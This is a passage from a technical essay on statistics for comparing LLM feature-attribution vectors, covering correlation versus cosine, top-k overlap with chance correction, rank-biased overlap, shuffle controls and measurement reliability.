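The conversion from Kendall to Pearson is rough, because attributions with a few dominant words are not normally distributed and the published figures are averages over many texts. Even after conversion, a gap between the two statistics remains on IMDB and TREC, and the reordering of small scores may well explain it. The conversion explains none of the gap in the Rashomon example, where a Kendall of −0.43 would correspond to a Pearson of −0.63.

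Spearman's scale is much closer to Pearson's than Kendall's is. Under the same normal assumption, a Pearson correlation of 0.63 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.61 (own calculation), so a large gap between Spearman and Pearson is more informative than one between Kendall and Pearson.

A higher score is also weak evidence that a statistic is better, because a formula that always returned 1 would score highest. Showing that Pearson is the better choice would require cases where the true agreement is known, or evidence that the small differences in rank are noise.

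The choice of statistic can also reverse a conclusion. Jukić and colleagues tested whether attribution methods agree more when a model is trained with a conicity penalty, which pushes its internal representations of different words apart. For the LSTM on SUBJ, average Kendall fell from 0.52 to 0.48 while average Pearson rose from 0.66 to 0.70. On IMDB, Kendall rose from 0.47 to 0.52 while Pearson fell from 0.72 to 0.64. A difference in units cannot explain these reversals, though small differences between averages could partly be chance.

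### The argument for Spearman

Admoni and colleagues compare answers with explanations and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that Spearman spreads the explanations of an answer further apart, while cosine squeezes them together because of its "sensitivity to attribution scale". These are their average scores for the 8B model on ECQA, with five explanations per answer:

| Attribution method | Statistic | Worst | Mean | Best |
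|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LIME | Cosine | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| LIME | Spearman | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.318 |
| Layer Integrated Gradients | Cosine | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Layer Integrated Gradients | Spearman | 0.338 | 0.417 | 0.491 |

With LIME, the gap between the best and worst explanation is about 0.27 for Spearman and 0.01 for cosine.

"Scale" must mean that a few large entries dominate the score, since cosine ignores the overall size of the attributions. This is a familiar problem with embeddings. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that a single coordinate accounts for 41% of the variance in GPT-2, and that two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996. Across 19 embedding models, using ranks helped more where one coordinate was more dominant. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) had also suggested Spearman as a remedy, because a huge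 value counts as just one rank.

The analogy is limited because a large entry in an attribution vector may belong to the word that produced the answer, whereas a coordinate that makes random sentences look nearly identical is a nuisance. Replacing the 40 points for "metal" with a rank of 1 removes much of what the test is supposed to compare.

Part of the wider spread may be noise, so it does not settle the question either. If all five explanations rely on the same few important words, their cosines should be close together, and the differences in Spearman may come from the order of words that barely matter.

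Admoni and colleagues also show that the cosines of the best and worst explanations overlap heavily across the dataset, whereas the Spearman scores are more distinct. If their margins of error are standard errors over the roughly 1,088 test questions, a question's average cosine under LIME typically varies by about 0.04 between questions (own calculation). This is four times the gap between the best and worst explanation of a single answer, which may explain the overlap. The overlap is a problem when judging one explanation on its own, but not when choosing training examples, because the candidates all explain the same answer and only their order matters.

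They also claim that Spearman is consistently higher than cosine, and so models preserve the order of features better than their sizes. The scores given earlier include two exceptions, both with LIME and the 8B model, on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Even without these exceptions, a higher Spearman score would not show that models preserve order better, because the two formulas respond differently to the same error.

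Finally, they trained models to prefer explanations with high Spearman scores and found that cosine also improved, by up to 92.8%. They see this as evidence that the models did not exploit noise. The largest gain, from about 0.011 to 0.021, seems real because it is several times the reported margin of error, but it is tiny. Both statistics also come from the same vectors, so their improving together is weaker evidence than improvement on an independent measure would be.

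### A Spearman of 0.42 beside a cosine of 0.02

The Layer Integrated Gradients scores are the strangest in the table because the two vectors rank the words in broadly the same order but have a cosine of almost zero.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to predicting human ratings of words, suggests that when Spearman is higher than Pearson, the agreement lies mainly in the middle of the scale and items at the extremes agree less. For attributions, this would mean that the many small entries are in a similar order but the few large ones do not match.

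Two words are enough to make the cosine low while the Spearman correlation stays high. Suppose a prompt has 50 words. One word scores 100 in the answer vector and 1 in the explanation vector, and another has the reverse. The other 48 have evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1, identical in both vectors. The cosine is 0.02, and the Spearman correlation is 1.00 to two decimal places. Without the two high-scoring words, the cosine is exactly 1 (own calculations).

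The reported margins suggest that the near-zero average does not come from large positive and negative scores cancelling out. For cosine with Layer Integrated Gradients on ECQA, the margins are only 0.0002 to 0.0003. If they are standard errors, scores for individual questions vary by about 0.01 or less, whereas the cosines of unrelated random vectors with 50 entries would vary by about 0.14 (own calculations). Something systematic seems to be keeping nearly every cosine close to zero.

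The largest entries in these vectors may well come from a fixed part of the prompt. Admoni and colleagues exclude formatting markers but, as far as their list shows, not the words of the instructions. If one instruction word dominates the answer vector and a different one dominates the explanation vector, the cosine will be close to zero for almost every question, however the model treats the question itself. This is a guess, but it is easy to test by looking up the largest entries in each published attribution vector and recomputing the cosine without them.

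The Spearman score also needs checking because, as suggested earlier, distances from the reference input may inflate it. The low cosine may therefore understate self-consistency, and the high Spearman may overstate it. Choosing one statistic over the other would not fix either problem.

### How far to trust the order of small attributions

The dispute would be easier to settle if someone measured the same attributions twice. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, did this while studying whether open models can stand in for closed ones. They gave 11 models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text, removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how the model's preference for "true" over "false" changed. They repeated the whole procedure five times. The table shows how well the attributions from different runs agreed, for five of the models:

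| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.953 | 0.869 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.996 | 0.983 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Spearman fell well below Pearson for both GPT models, even though only noise in the hosted services differed between runs. Chlenski and colleagues explain that many attributions were close to zero and their order changed between runs. This result supports the argument for Pearson better than the comparison by Jukić and colleagues does, because the true agreement between repeated runs should be close to perfect.

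Noise explains only part of the gap between Spearman and Pearson. When Chlenski and colleagues compared the attributions of different models, the median Spearman correlation was 0.39, while the median squared Pearson correlation was 0.45, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.67 (own calculation). Pearson was also higher than Spearman for the open models they ran themselves, which gave identical results every time. The order of small attributions in those models was therefore reproducible, but it differed from model to model. Spearman reflected this real difference, though it only concerned sentences with little effect on the answer.

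The same experiments contain a case where ranks did better. Chlenski and colleagues checked whether the change in one model's internal state when a sentence is removed predicts the size of another model's attribution. The median Spearman correlation was 0.49, but the squared Pearson correlation was only 0.11, or about 0.33 unsquared. They traced the low value to the system prompt, the instructions that come before the question. For the passage's sentences alone, the squared correlation was 0.43, or about 0.65 unsquared. A few unusual pieces of text had obscured the relationship, and removing them raised the correlation more than switching to ranks did.

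In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) found a similar gap in an image-generation model. They estimated how strongly internal features influence each other, then switched features off one at a time to measure the actual effects. For features that process the image, the median Pearson correlation between estimate and effect was 0.78 and the median Spearman was 0.69. For features that process the text prompt, the medians were 0.76 and 0.56. A few strong influences dominate the Pearson correlation. Among the weaker ones, two influences with similar estimates could have actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

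Mazur and colleagues attribute the order among those similar pairs to noise. However, they were comparing an estimate with a measured effect rather than repeating one measurement, so some of the scatter could be error in the estimates. In that case, the lower Spearman correlation correctly shows that the method is worse at predicting weak influences. Im and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients tracked the effects of their edits less well when they included every token instead of a selection. They also suspect noise, in the many small scores, but did not test for it.

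A low Spearman correlation between the attributions for an answer and its explanation could therefore mean that the two depend on different words, or that the attributions were too noisy to show that they depend on the same ones. The score alone cannot distinguish these cases. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes the same point about tests that scramble a model's weights and check whether its attributions change. It proves that, as long as the ranks are not negatively related, random noise is enough to minimize the expected Spearman correlation.

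### Matching the statistic to the claim

| Claim | Statistic | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The answer and explanation depend on the same words in similar proportions | Cosine; Pearson if all the contributions are positive | Whether template words or punctuation are among the largest entries |
| The words have a similar order of importance throughout | Spearman or Kendall | Whether small contributions keep their order when the attribution is repeated |
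| Words that favoured the answer also favoured the explanation | Sign agreement | Whether the contributions are clearly different from zero |
| The same few words matter most | Top-k overlap | How many words to count |

For most tests of self-consistency, cosine is the better main statistic. These tests assume that the words that produced the answer should also matter to the explanation, but they do not require words like "in" and "on" to keep the same rank order. Cosine also treats a contribution of zero as no effect. When all the contributions are positive, Pearson is preferable because their shared mean inflates cosine. With either statistic, the main risk is that a single irrelevant token determines the score. Removing that token is usually better than giving every word equal weight.

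Chlenski and colleagues also chose Pearson to test a specific claim. If a simple linear map connects two models' internal representations, one model's attributions should be roughly a constant multiple of the other's. The squared Pearson correlation measures how much of the variation such a multiple can explain. Spearman would not test this, because it is just as high when the relationship is curved.

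Ranks suit claims about order, especially when each item combines many small attributions. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a medical image classifier relied on signs of a patient's sex. They expected a classifier that relied on those signs to rank image regions much as a model trained to predict sex would. They averaged the attributions within each region, ranked the regions in each image and took each region's median rank across all the test images. Combining so much data should make these ranks much less noisy than the ranks of single words.

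Ranks are also the usual choice for comparing different attribution methods, since nearly all the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought the raw values were not comparable. Cosine and Pearson both ignore overall scale, so different units alone don't rule them out, but they can be distorted if one method exaggerates large effects relative to small ones. This matters less when comparing an answer with its explanation, because the same method produces both vectors.

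Some questions need several statistics. In the *XU-RS* experiments described earlier, Achara and colleagues checked whether attributions stayed stable when they changed the reference prompts or random seeds. They divided each prompt into six sections (the question, four options and the answer prefix) and set a separate requirement for each aspect:

- **Order of the sections:** a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90.
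- **The most important option:** the same one in at least 80% of cases.
- **The 20 highest-ranked tokens:** an average overlap of at least 75%.
- **Each section's share of the total:** a median difference of at most 0.02.

With six sections and no ties, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers Spearman's correlation to 0.94, and swapping two separate pairs lowers it to 0.89 (own calculations). A threshold of 0.90 therefore allows one such swap but not two. In a prompt with 50 words, two swaps would leave the correlation above 0.999, so the same threshold would be far less strict.

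Reporting Spearman alongside cosine takes almost no extra work once the vectors exist, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at the individual words. A useful third number is the share of each vector's squared length that comes from its few largest entries. In the metal example, "metal" and "melts" account for 90% of the answer vector's squared length (own calculation), so its cosine with any explanation depends mostly on those two words.

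## Choosing how many top features to compare

Most people who use attributions look only at the highest scores. The data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues typically checked the top 5 to 10 features, and 21 of the 25 called that set the most critical information they had. Top-k overlap likewise uses only the $k$ highest-scored words from each vector, so the choice of $k$ can matter as much as the choice of formula.

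### What counts as a match

Let $A_k$ and $E_k$ be the sets of $k$ highest-scored words in the answer vector and the explanation vector. The overlap is the share that they have in common:

$$O_k = \frac{|A_k \cap E_k|}{k}$$

These are the overlaps with the answer in the metal example (own calculations, like all those on this example):

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
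| Explanation 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Explanation 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the top two words, Explanation 1 matches the answer perfectly and Explanation 2 doesn't match at all. With four they tie, and with five Explanation 2 has twice the overlap. The longer list adds "hand", "warm" and "day", which Explanation 2 ranks at the top. The overlap counts every word on the list equally, even though those three words have only 23 of the answer's points, against 64 for "metal" and "melts".

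**Jaccard similarity** divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. For lists of equal length it equals $O_k/(2-O_k)$, so an overlap of 0.8 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.67. The two measures always rank explanations in the same order on a single question, but their averages over several questions can rank models differently. For example, if model A has an overlap of 0.6 on each of two questions and model B has 1 on one and 0 on the other, A has the higher average overlap (0.6 against 0.5) but B has the higher average Jaccard similarity (0.50 against 0.43, own calculation).

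Krishna and colleagues also define stricter versions. Rank agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same position on both lists, and signed rank agreement also requires the same sign. At $k=5$, Explanation 2 has an overlap of 0.8 but a rank agreement of 0, because each of the four shared words has a different position on the two lists. Rank agreement is too strict for most tests of self-consistency, since two words with nearly equal scores can swap places, and then neither counts.

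Signs also affect which words get onto the list, so a report needs to state whether it ranked them by absolute or signed value. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of four features with scores of 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. It follows Krishna and colleagues in ranking by absolute value, so the top two are the second and third features. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) takes the highest signed values instead, which would select the third and first.

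Tied scores can make two top-$k$ lists overlap even when the attributions have no important words in common. Suppose a prompt has 20 words, and only the 10th and 11th have nonzero scores for the answer, while only the 15th and 16th do for the explanation. At $k=5$, software that breaks ties by position fills the remaining three places in both lists with the first three words of the prompt, so the overlap is 0.6 (own calculation). Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found the same problem in comparisons of search results, where breaking ties by document ID inflated similarity. Averaging over all possible orders of the tied items avoids this problem.

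### How much overlap to expect by chance

Take any word on the answer's list. If the explanation's list were $k$ words drawn at random from $n$, it would include that word with probability $k/n$. The expected overlap is therefore $k/n$, which grows with $k$. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, derived this for algorithms that choose different features each time they run, and proposed a corrected index:

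$$C_k = \frac{O_k - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

The index is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for unrelated ones. In the metal example it gives:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected by chance | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Explanation 1, corrected | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.20 | −0.67 | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
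| Explanation 2, corrected | −0.11 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Explanation 1's overlap of 0.75 at $k=8$ is below the 0.80 expected by chance. Correcting for chance can't settle which explanation agrees better, though, because both have the same chance level at any given $k$, so their ranking still reverses at $k=4$.

A single question can also do well by luck. The probability that two random lists share exactly $r$ words is:

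$$P(r) = \binom{k}{r}\binom{n-k}{k-r} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When the top five of ten words are compared, an overlap of 0.8 or more arises by chance 10% of the time. When the top two are compared, full overlap arises by chance 2% of the time, so Explanation 1's perfect score at $k=2$ is less likely to arise by chance than Explanation 2's 0.8 at $k=5$. Explanation 2's perfect score at $k=6$ is even less likely, at 0.5% (own calculations). Both results reflect real features of the vectors, and which one matters depends on the claim being tested.

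The Jaccard similarity expected by chance also rises as more features are compared. *Fuzzy Jaccard Index* (2020) approximates this chance level as $k/(2n-k)$, or 0.33 for five words out of ten. When Kuncheva compared random sequences of features, Jaccard similarity rose with the length of the list, while the corrected index stayed near 0.

The chance level for rank agreement is $1/n$ for every $k$, because a word has one chance in $n$ of holding the same position in both rankings (own calculation). The chance level for overlap, by contrast, rises with $k$. This helps explain why the two measures can move in opposite directions on the same data. When Aswani and Shetty compared attention with DeepLIFT on the XSum news dataset, overlap rose as $k$ went from 2 to 11, while rank agreement fell from about 0.2. Chance probably accounts for much of the rise in overlap, but not for the fall in rank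 agreement.

The formula $k/n$ assumes that every word is equally likely to make the list. If nouns were more likely to make both lists, as in the earlier removal-test example, the expected overlap would be higher than $k/n$.

### Why a fixed k favours short prompts

The same $k$ means different things in prompts of different lengths. Suppose two lists of five words share three of them (own calculations):

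| Words in the prompt | Overlap | Expected by chance | Corrected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

Without a correction for chance overlap, a model can look more self-consistent on a dataset of short questions than on one of long questions. In an extreme case, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 5 of 7 features in data on criminal defendants. Any two such lists share at least three features, so their overlap is at least 0.6, and two random lists would overlap by 0.71 on average (own calculation).

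Shortening the text can raise the overlap for the same reason. Aswani and Shetty divided news articles into segments of related sentences and computed attributions within each segment. On CNN/Daily Mail, the overlap between attention and Gradient SHAP at $k=4$ rose from 0.33 to 0.67. They concluded that segmenting reduces disagreement between attribution methods.

The articles average about 760 words, or perhaps 30 sentences. Choosing four sentences out of 30 gives a chance level of 0.13, so an overlap of 0.33 becomes 0.23 after correcting for chance. If the segments have about seven sentences, an overlap of 0.67 also becomes 0.23 (own calculations). The whole improvement could therefore come from having fewer sentences to choose from. Aswani and Shetty found no comparable improvement in rank correlation or pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't rise as the text gets shorter.

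Using a fixed percentage of the words, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did with their 10, 20 and 30% removal levels, gives every prompt roughly the same chance level. It leaves two problems:

- **Luck still plays a larger part in short prompts.** With the top 20%, an overlap of at least one half arises by chance 38% of the time in a ten-word prompt and 2% of the time in a 50-word prompt (own calculations).
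- **The number of important words may not grow with the prompt.** If two words determine the answer to a 200-word question, a list of the top 20% has 38 others on it.

### Letting each input set its own k

Kamp and colleagues proposed in 2023 calculating $k$ from the attributions. Their method selects each token that scores higher than both of its neighbours and higher than the average score for the whole text. The number of selected tokens is $k$, so it can differ between inputs and between attribution methods.

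In the metal example, "metal" is the only peak for the answer and for Explanation 1, while Explanation 2 has two peaks, "hand" and "warm". The rule gives a sensible result here, but it drops "melts", which has 24 of the answer's points, because "metal" is next to it. "Warm" also has 24 points in Explanation 2, but the rule keeps it because its neighbours have low scores. Kamp and colleagues skip high-scoring neighbours because they think adjacent high scores often belong to one signal. That is reasonable for two pieces of a phrase, but less reasonable for "metal melts", where each word contributes something different.

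They tested the rule with the same model, dataset and six attribution methods that they later used to study phrases. Their agreement score is the share of methods that selected a token, averaged over all tokens that at least one method selected. For two methods this equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is Jaccard similarity (own calculation), so a score of 0.5 means that the two methods selected no tokens in common.

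With a small fixed $k$, LIME and SHAP stood out as agreeing with each other, while Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed least with the other methods. Choosing $k$ per input narrowed this gap. It raised agreement for the gradient multiplied by the input by 0.10 compared with a fixed $k$ of 1, but by only 0.01 compared with a fixed $k$ of 5. Compared with a fixed $k$ above 5, it did not raise agreement for that method or for Integrated Gradients.

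Part of this gain came from longer lists, which overlap more by chance. The rule selected an average of 7.3 tokens for Integrated Gradients and 4.5 for SHAP. In the 2024 study, Kamp and colleagues checked for this effect by shuffling each method's scores among the tokens and measuring the method's agreement with the shuffled version. Integrated Gradients agreed slightly less with the other methods (0.58 to 0.59) than with its own shuffled scores (0.60).

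Raising the threshold fixed the problem. When a peak had to exceed the average of only the positive scores, the average $k$ fell to between 3.3 and 4.6, and every method agreed more with the other methods than with a shuffled version of its own scores.

A per-input $k$ usually produces lists of different lengths, which Kuncheva's index does not allow. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, generalise it. For two lists with an average length of $\bar k$, of which $u$ words are on only one list, their formula reduces to:

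$$1 - \frac{u}{2\bar k\,(1-\bar k/n)}$$

With the peaks from the metal example, this gives 1 for Explanation 1 and −0.18 for Explanation 2 (own calculations).

### Tokens or phrases

The unit of comparison changes both $n$ and what counts as the same choice. Kamp and colleagues examined phrases consisting of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". In 1,951 of them the plain gradient selected the noun, and in 899 of those the gradient multiplied by the input selected the determiner. Comparing tokens counts this as disagreement, even though both methods point to the same phrase.

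With the original per-input rule, average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. The reported chance levels are 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so agreement seems to exceed chance by more for phrases (0.12) than for tokens (0.07).

However, those chance levels assume a fixed $k$ of 4, and the per-input rule selects more than four features. The shuffled scores are a better comparison because they went through the same rule. Across the six methods, they average 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, about 0.03 below the unshuffled results in both cases (own calculations). Shuffling may break up runs of high scores and create extra peaks, so this comparison could be somewhat too strict. Even so, most of the extra agreement on phrases looks like it is due to chance.

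Krishna and colleagues suggest that the unit also matters for images. LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top features when the features were image regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels. These two results also differ in their methods and statistics, so they don't isolate the effect of the unit.

Phrases matter less when comparing an answer with its explanation, because a method that ranks determiners highly probably does so in both vectors. Tokens or whole words are simpler here, but phrases are a useful second check when low overlap seems to come from neighbouring words.

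### Using every k at once

Plotting the overlap for every $k$, with a line for the chance level, avoids choosing a single $k$. In the metal example, the overlap for Explanation 1 would be far above chance at the top of the list and below chance from $k=5$ onwards, and the pattern for Explanation 2 would be the reverse.

Averaging the curve into one number brings the problem back. Over $k=1$ to 9, Explanation 1 has the higher average overlap, 0.68 against 0.63. After correction for chance, Explanation 2 has the higher average, 0.49 against 0.11 (own calculations). The correction divides by $1-k/n$, which is small for long lists, so it magnifies differences among the least important words.

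**Rank-biased overlap** is a weighted average that favours the top of the list. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* introduced it for comparing rankings such as search results. In the notation used here, the formula that Corsi and Urbano give is:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{\,k-1} O_k$$

The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes it as the probability that a reader who has reached one position goes on to the next. An impatient reader has a low $p$ and sees mostly the first few words. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* uses the measure alongside Spearman and Kendall to compare rankings of training documents rather than words.

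For the metal example, with the overlap staying at 1 once both lists include all ten words (own calculations):

| p | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Expected by chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Explanation 1 is ahead for every value of $p$, which suits a test that gives the most weight to the top words. But the scores are hard to interpret without the last column. At $p=0.9$, 35% of the weight falls beyond the tenth word, where any two rankings of the same ten words agree completely. The chance level is $(1-p^n)/(n(1-p))$, which at this $p$ falls from 0.65 for ten words to 0.05 for 200 (own calculations). So rank-biased overlap favours short prompts, as a fixed $k$ does, and needs the same kind of correction.

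Programs that compute rank-biased overlap differ in how they handle the end of the list. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which compares AI search results, points out that if the sum stops there, two identical lists of five score only 0.41 at $p=0.9$. You can tell which version a program uses by scoring a list against itself.

It is easier to choose $p$ by deciding how much weight the top ranks should get. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) compared human and model rankings of 13 texts. It set $p$ so that about 86% of the weight fell on the top five ranks, because people were expected to put the best texts there. This requires a $p$ of about 0.8 (own calculation).

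### Fixing k before seeing the scores

A good reason for choosing a particular $k$ doesn't depend on the agreement scores. If researchers plant a two-word hint in the prompt and want to know whether it drives both outputs, $k=2$ follows from the design. If an interface highlights five words, using $k=5$ compares the words its users see. A common reason for using $k=4$ on E-SNLI is that people highlighted four words on average, but that average reflects what people find important rather than what the model used.

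Without such a reason, the answer vector alone can set $k$. One rule is to take the fewest words that make up 60% of the answer's total absolute contribution, and to use the same number for the explanation. In the metal example this gives two words. A threshold of 80% would give four, and the two explanations tie at four, so the threshold should also be fixed in advance. Because $k$ then varies between questions, the average should use the corrected index.

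Choosing $k$ after seeing the scores can make unrelated rankings appear to agree. If someone compared unrelated rankings of ten words and kept the best corrected score from $k=1$, 2 and 3 for each question, the average would be 0.23 instead of 0 (own calculation). Picking one $k$ for a whole dataset inflates the score less, because chance agreement partly averages out over the questions. However, it still lets a researcher choose the conclusion when the curves cross, as they do in the metal example.

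Nogueira and colleagues found at least 15 measures of how consistently algorithms select features, and warn that researchers may, perhaps unintentionally, choose the one that makes their algorithm look best. Top-k comparisons add more choices, since researchers must also pick $k$, the unit and how to treat signs. Researchers who need to explore these settings can do so on a small set of questions and then report results on others. Publishing the curve for every $k$ next to the main result lets readers see whether a different $k$ would have reversed it.

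## Finding the chance level and the reliability of a score

In the metal example, the cosine similarity between the answer and Explanation 2 is 0.43. To interpret this score, we need to know what unrelated vectors would score and how much the score would change if someone repeated the measurement.

### Shuffling one vector

The simplest way to make two vectors unrelated is to leave the answer vector alone and deal the explanation's numbers out to the words at random. Doing this a thousand times gives a distribution of scores, and the average of that distribution is a chance level. For cosine, a formula gives the average directly. After a shuffle, each answer contribution meets the explanation's mean contribution on average, so with $m$ words the expected cosine is:

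$$\frac{m\,\bar a\,\bar e}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

In the metal example both means are 10 and both sums of squares are 2,408, so the chance level is 1,000/2,408, or 0.42. Explanation 2's cosine of 0.43 is therefore no better than chance. The table compares both explanations with all possible shuffles (own calculations):

| Statistic | Average over shuffles | Standard deviation | Explanation 1 | Shuffles scoring as high | Explanation 2 | Shuffles scoring as high |
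|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cosine | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 1% | 0.43 | 35% |
| Spearman | 0 | 0.33 | −0.02 | about half | 0.71 | 1% |

Comparing the scores with chance does not resolve the disagreement between cosine and Spearman. Explanation 1 is far above chance on cosine, and Explanation 2 is far above chance on Spearman. A chance level therefore helps to interpret each statistic but is not a basis for choosing between them.

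Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations all average 0 over shuffles. For Pearson, this is because subtracting the means removes the part of the cosine that shuffling leaves unchanged. Here, rescaling the cosine as in the top-k correction, (0.43 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), gives 0.02, which is Explanation 2's Pearson correlation. The standard deviation of Pearson and Spearman over shuffles is $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, so shuffling often produces a correlation of 0.3 in a ten-word question but rarely does in a 200-word prompt.

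For signed attributions, the cosine's chance level is closer to 0, but not necessarily 0. Parcalabescu and Frank highlight average CC-SHAP scores of 0.10 or more as high, but do not report what unrelated vectors would score. Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output with the whole prompt and with none of it. A model usually gives its own text more probability with the prompt, so positive contributions probably outweigh negative ones. If positive contributions made up 65% of the total absolute attribution in both vectors, and the contributions were normally distributed, unrelated vectors would have an average cosine of 0.06. At 75%, the average would be 0.16 (own calculations), which is above the 0.10 threshold. Shuffling the existing vectors would show the actual chance level without running the model again.

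A chance level should come from the actual attributions rather than idealised ones. In the comparison by Kamp and colleagues described earlier, Integrated Gradients exceeded the chance level computed from made-up lists but not the one computed from its own shuffled scores.

### Controls that keep the structure of the prompt

Shuffling removes both the link between an answer and its explanation and any general preference for nouns, for the text of the options, or for tokens far from the reference input. A score can therefore exceed its shuffled version merely because both vectors share such a preference.

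Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) addressed the same problem for images in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. They compared 14 attribution methods with a control that gives every pixel a random value, and noted that an edge detector could serve instead. An edge detector marks outlines without using the model, so a method that cannot outperform it may only be finding outlines. For text, a comparable control could score each word by its length or part of speech.

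A less drastic option is to restrict the shuffle. In the metal example, one could shuffle the six content words among themselves and the four function words among themselves. A further option is to have the model explain a different answer to the same question. Suppose a researcher writes "mercury" in place of the model's answer and asks the model to justify it, and the attributions for that justification are 30 for "metal", 30 for "melts", 12 each for "hand" and "warm", 6 for "day", 3 each for "Which" and "your", 2 for "in", and 1 each for "on" and "a". The cosines with the answer "gallium" would be (own calculations, with invented attributions):

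| Comparison | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Observed score | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| All words shuffled | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled within content and function words | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Explanation of "mercury" | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Explanation 2 falls below chance once the shuffle is restricted to words of the same class. Explanation 1 easily passes both shuffle tests, but the justification of an answer the model never gave agrees with "gallium" slightly better than Explanation 1 does. An explanation of any answer to this question would probably draw on "metal" and "melts".

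Gallium and mercury are both metals with low melting points, so a faithful explanation of either answer would use the same words, and Explanation 1 may still be faithful. The control rules out the stronger claim that the agreement is specific to the answer the model gave. It works best when the alternative answer needs different evidence. Somebody also has to read the forced explanations, because a model may refuse to defend an answer it classifies as wrong.

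Pairing the answer vector from one question with the explanation vector from another tests for agreement that comes from the template. Different questions have different words, so only the template words line up exactly. Another option is to compare the total contributions within each section of the prompt, such as the question and each option. If mismatched pairs agree almost as well as matched ones, the layout of the prompt is producing the score.

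Layer Integrated Gradients needs its own control, because the high Spearman correlations that Admoni and colleagues report with it, around 0.42 on ECQA, may partly reflect distances from the reference input, as suggested earlier. Computing attributions for a fixed, irrelevant sentence after the same prompt would test this, and takes one extra attribution per question. If the attributions for "The train leaves at noon" had a correlation of 0.35 with those for the answer, little of the 0.42 would remain to be explained.

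Achara and colleagues show how much a matched control can change how a score is interpreted. In one synthetic medical question, an eight-token test result received 23% of the attribution within the 29-token case description, while other runs of eight neighbouring tokens in the same description averaged 26%. Without that comparison, 23% would seem substantial for a single clue.

### Repeating the measurement

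LIME and sampled SHAP use random subsets of the prompt, so a second run with a new seed gives different attributions for the same text. Rerunning them on a fixed explanation with new seeds measures this noise. Sampling a new explanation from the model also changes the text, so the attributions then vary with the model's own behaviour as well as the noise. A study that only samples new explanations cannot separate these two sources of variation.

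One can also measure the reliability of either a vector or a score. A vector is reliable when the words keep their contributions, and a score is reliable when the explanations, questions or models keep their agreement scores. Vectors can be fairly reliable while the scores are not, if the explanations being compared hardly differ.

In the *XU-RS* experiments, Achara and colleagues checked attribution vectors for a classifier built on Llama-2-7B by repeating the attributions on 20 medical questions with two new seeds. They applied the requirements listed earlier for section order, top option, top-20 overlap and section shares. Attributions from one collection of 1,024 reference prompts failed the ranking checks, but the average across three such collections passed. They also recomputed the average leaving out one collection at a time, but point out that these results are not independent repeats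 because they share most of their data.

Averaging helps by a predictable amount if the errors are independent. When one run has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ runs has reliability:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

Three runs with a reliability of 0.5 each therefore average to 0.75.

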